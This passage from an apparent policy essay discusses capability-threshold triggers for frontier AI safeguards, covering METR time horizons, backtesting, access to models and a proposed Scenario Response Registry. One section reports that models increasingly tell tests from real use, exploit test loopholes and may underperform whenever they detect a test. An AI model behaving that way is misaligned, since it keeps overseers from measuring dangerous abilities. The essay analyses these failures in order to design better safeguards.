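| AISI, cyber, estimated in February 2026: 4.7 months | 41% | 17% | 3% |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of work. If the response takes a year, the trigger would be at 44 hours on METR's slowest trend, 23 hours on the middle one and 9 hours on the fastest. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so METR could reliably detect only the 9-hour trigger. METR added this warning in May 2026, on the day it published a result for Claude Mythos Preview. In November, *AI R&D-relevant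 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The trigger is also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-year trigger at 9 to 21 percent. The reading itself may be wrong by more than that. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, a range of about two doublings, or nine months of progress at the 131-day rate. METR also corrected an error in its method in March 2026, so the January estimates may be slightly off.

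Trends can change while a safeguard is being built. AISI nearly halved its estimate of the cyber doubling time in three months, and two later models did better than both estimates predicted. Doubling the speed of progress lowers the trigger as much as doubling the response time. If time horizons grew twice as fast, roughly the speedup METR found in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, the one-year trigger on the middle trend would fall from 14 to about 2 percent.

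Other evidence suggests that the trigger could come later. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI can go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Models went through the easier range after 2023, so the doubling times may overstate how fast they will improve on longer tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that on OpenAI's real internal tasks, the length of task a model could handle with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If real attacks are as messy as real research, dangerous models may be further off than the test scores suggest.

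The largest uncertainty is where the harmful level lies, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to a given danger. AISI warns that its trend can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

A developer can reduce these problems by preparing before the trigger is reached, as the Uganda Red Cross did when it bought supplies at the start of the flood season. If the safeguard already exists and needs only two months of testing and installation, the trigger can be set at 62 to 81 percent of the harmful level on METR's three trends, instead of 6 to 28 percent. A mistake in estimating the doubling time then does less damage.

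### No past catastrophes for a backtest

Economists could test the Sahm rule on nine recessions, but there has been no AI catastrophe on which to test a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma".

Developers can partly backtest a trigger by running a new test on old models, as METR did when it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. If models that people have used for years without serious harm would have met the trigger, it is probably too sensitive. But a backtest can't show whether the trigger would miss a dangerous model, and it proves little about models that had strong safeguards.

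Simulation can help with misses. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends Robust Decision Making, which tests a plan against hundreds of plausible futures to find those in which it fails. Fisheries managers do something similar, though they have real surveys to build their models on.

Two-stage triggers are the best way to handle the lack of a record for checking thresholds, because a wrong guess about the first threshold only starts work that takes few resources, such as building a classifier. Someone still has to choose the second threshold, which triggers a pause, without such a record, but they choose it later, when more is known about the model.

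### Developers control access to the indicator

Anyone can read a river gauge, but an outsider needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear once METR could include internal models.

Other fields have weaker versions of this problem. For example, the Environment Agency counts its own closures of the Thames Barrier, but anyone on the riverbank can watch the gates close.

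The best response is to activate safeguards as a precaution, as with ASL-3 and OpenAI's High ratings. If safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold, a company gains nothing from testing carelessly or withholding a result. This works less well when the safeguards are expensive, because the company has a strong reason to claim that its model is safe. Someone else must judge that claim and have a legal right to see the evidence, which the European Commission already has.

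### Models that behave differently in tests

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A river's level, by contrast, doesn't change because someone is measuring it. The town that tested its well in the month with the lowest nitrate also got a misleading result, but that was because of the month an official chose, and another official could choose a different one.

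Repeating a test doesn't help if the model performs worse whenever it detects one, because it will do so each time. Requiring two high readings in a row made the radiation warnings on Mars more reliable because the errors were random. Precautionary activation doesn't help either if the test clearly but wrongly indicates that the model is safe.

Developers can add indicators that don't depend on how the model behaves in a test. They could give basic safeguards to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, before anyone tests it. Monitoring during real work, like OpenAI's, could then trigger stronger safeguards. This leaves little lead time, because the model may already be doing something dangerous when monitoring detects a problem. A bad test result should therefore be enough to add safeguards, but developers shouldn't remove them on the strength of a good result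 alone.

### Exchanging if-then plans before a crisis

If a stolen model turned up on servers in several countries, the developer, cloud companies, power grid operators and several governments would all have to act, and each would have to guess what the others were about to do. Mengesha argues that developers' policies focus on preventing such events and neglect how to coordinate afterwards. To address this, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry.

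1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan with a threshold, a response and the resources set aside for it.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. The panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

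The authority could keep sensitive plans confidential. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

As in the *Science* article, parties can disclose what they would do about a disaster without agreeing on how likely it is. Mengesha adds a reason to disclose it early. In experiments modelled on climate change, players stopped investing enough to avoid catastrophe when they didn't know where the threshold for it was, even though they wanted to cooperate. Each had less reason to contribute without knowing whether the others would.

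The proposal draws on existing institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require countries to report possible health emergencies within a set time. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators in each critical industry.

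These precedents support a shared vocabulary, a duty to notify and a regular place to meet. They give weaker support to a registry in which rival companies disclose what they would do. The institutions also took decades to build trust, and Mengesha acknowledges that countries' ability to carry out the health regulations still lags behind their commitments.

The registry would be most useful where one plan depends on another, as with the two flood triggers in Bangladesh. Anthropic and OpenAI also both have clauses that depend on what their competitors do. Those clauses are public, but few cloud providers or governments have published what they would do in response.

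Disclosure could also make things worse, because a developer that learns that none of its rivals would pause has less reason to pause itself. The bonds would give companies a reason to file high or vague thresholds so that they never had to act. Mengesha recognises that organisations might file plans they can't carry out, become overconfident or influence the choice of scenarios, but argues that starting now with an imperfect system is better than waiting for a perfect one. This argument is convincing for a small trial with a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, because it would cost little and could expose conflicts early. The bonds and regulatory rewards would need an authority that could check whether a company had met its own trigger.

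Chatham House, a London think tank, also proposes preparing legal tools in advance. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The United States had led the drafting years before countries were ready to adopt the agreement, so they could move quickly once they agreed. A draft treaty still depends on political will when the crisis comes. Chatham House therefore also recommends national emergency powers, such as temporary restrictions on AI operations, that take effect automatically under defined conditions and remain subject to judicial limits. Those powers would be a true if-then protocol, but each government would first have to choose an indicator, set a threshold and decide who measures the indicator.
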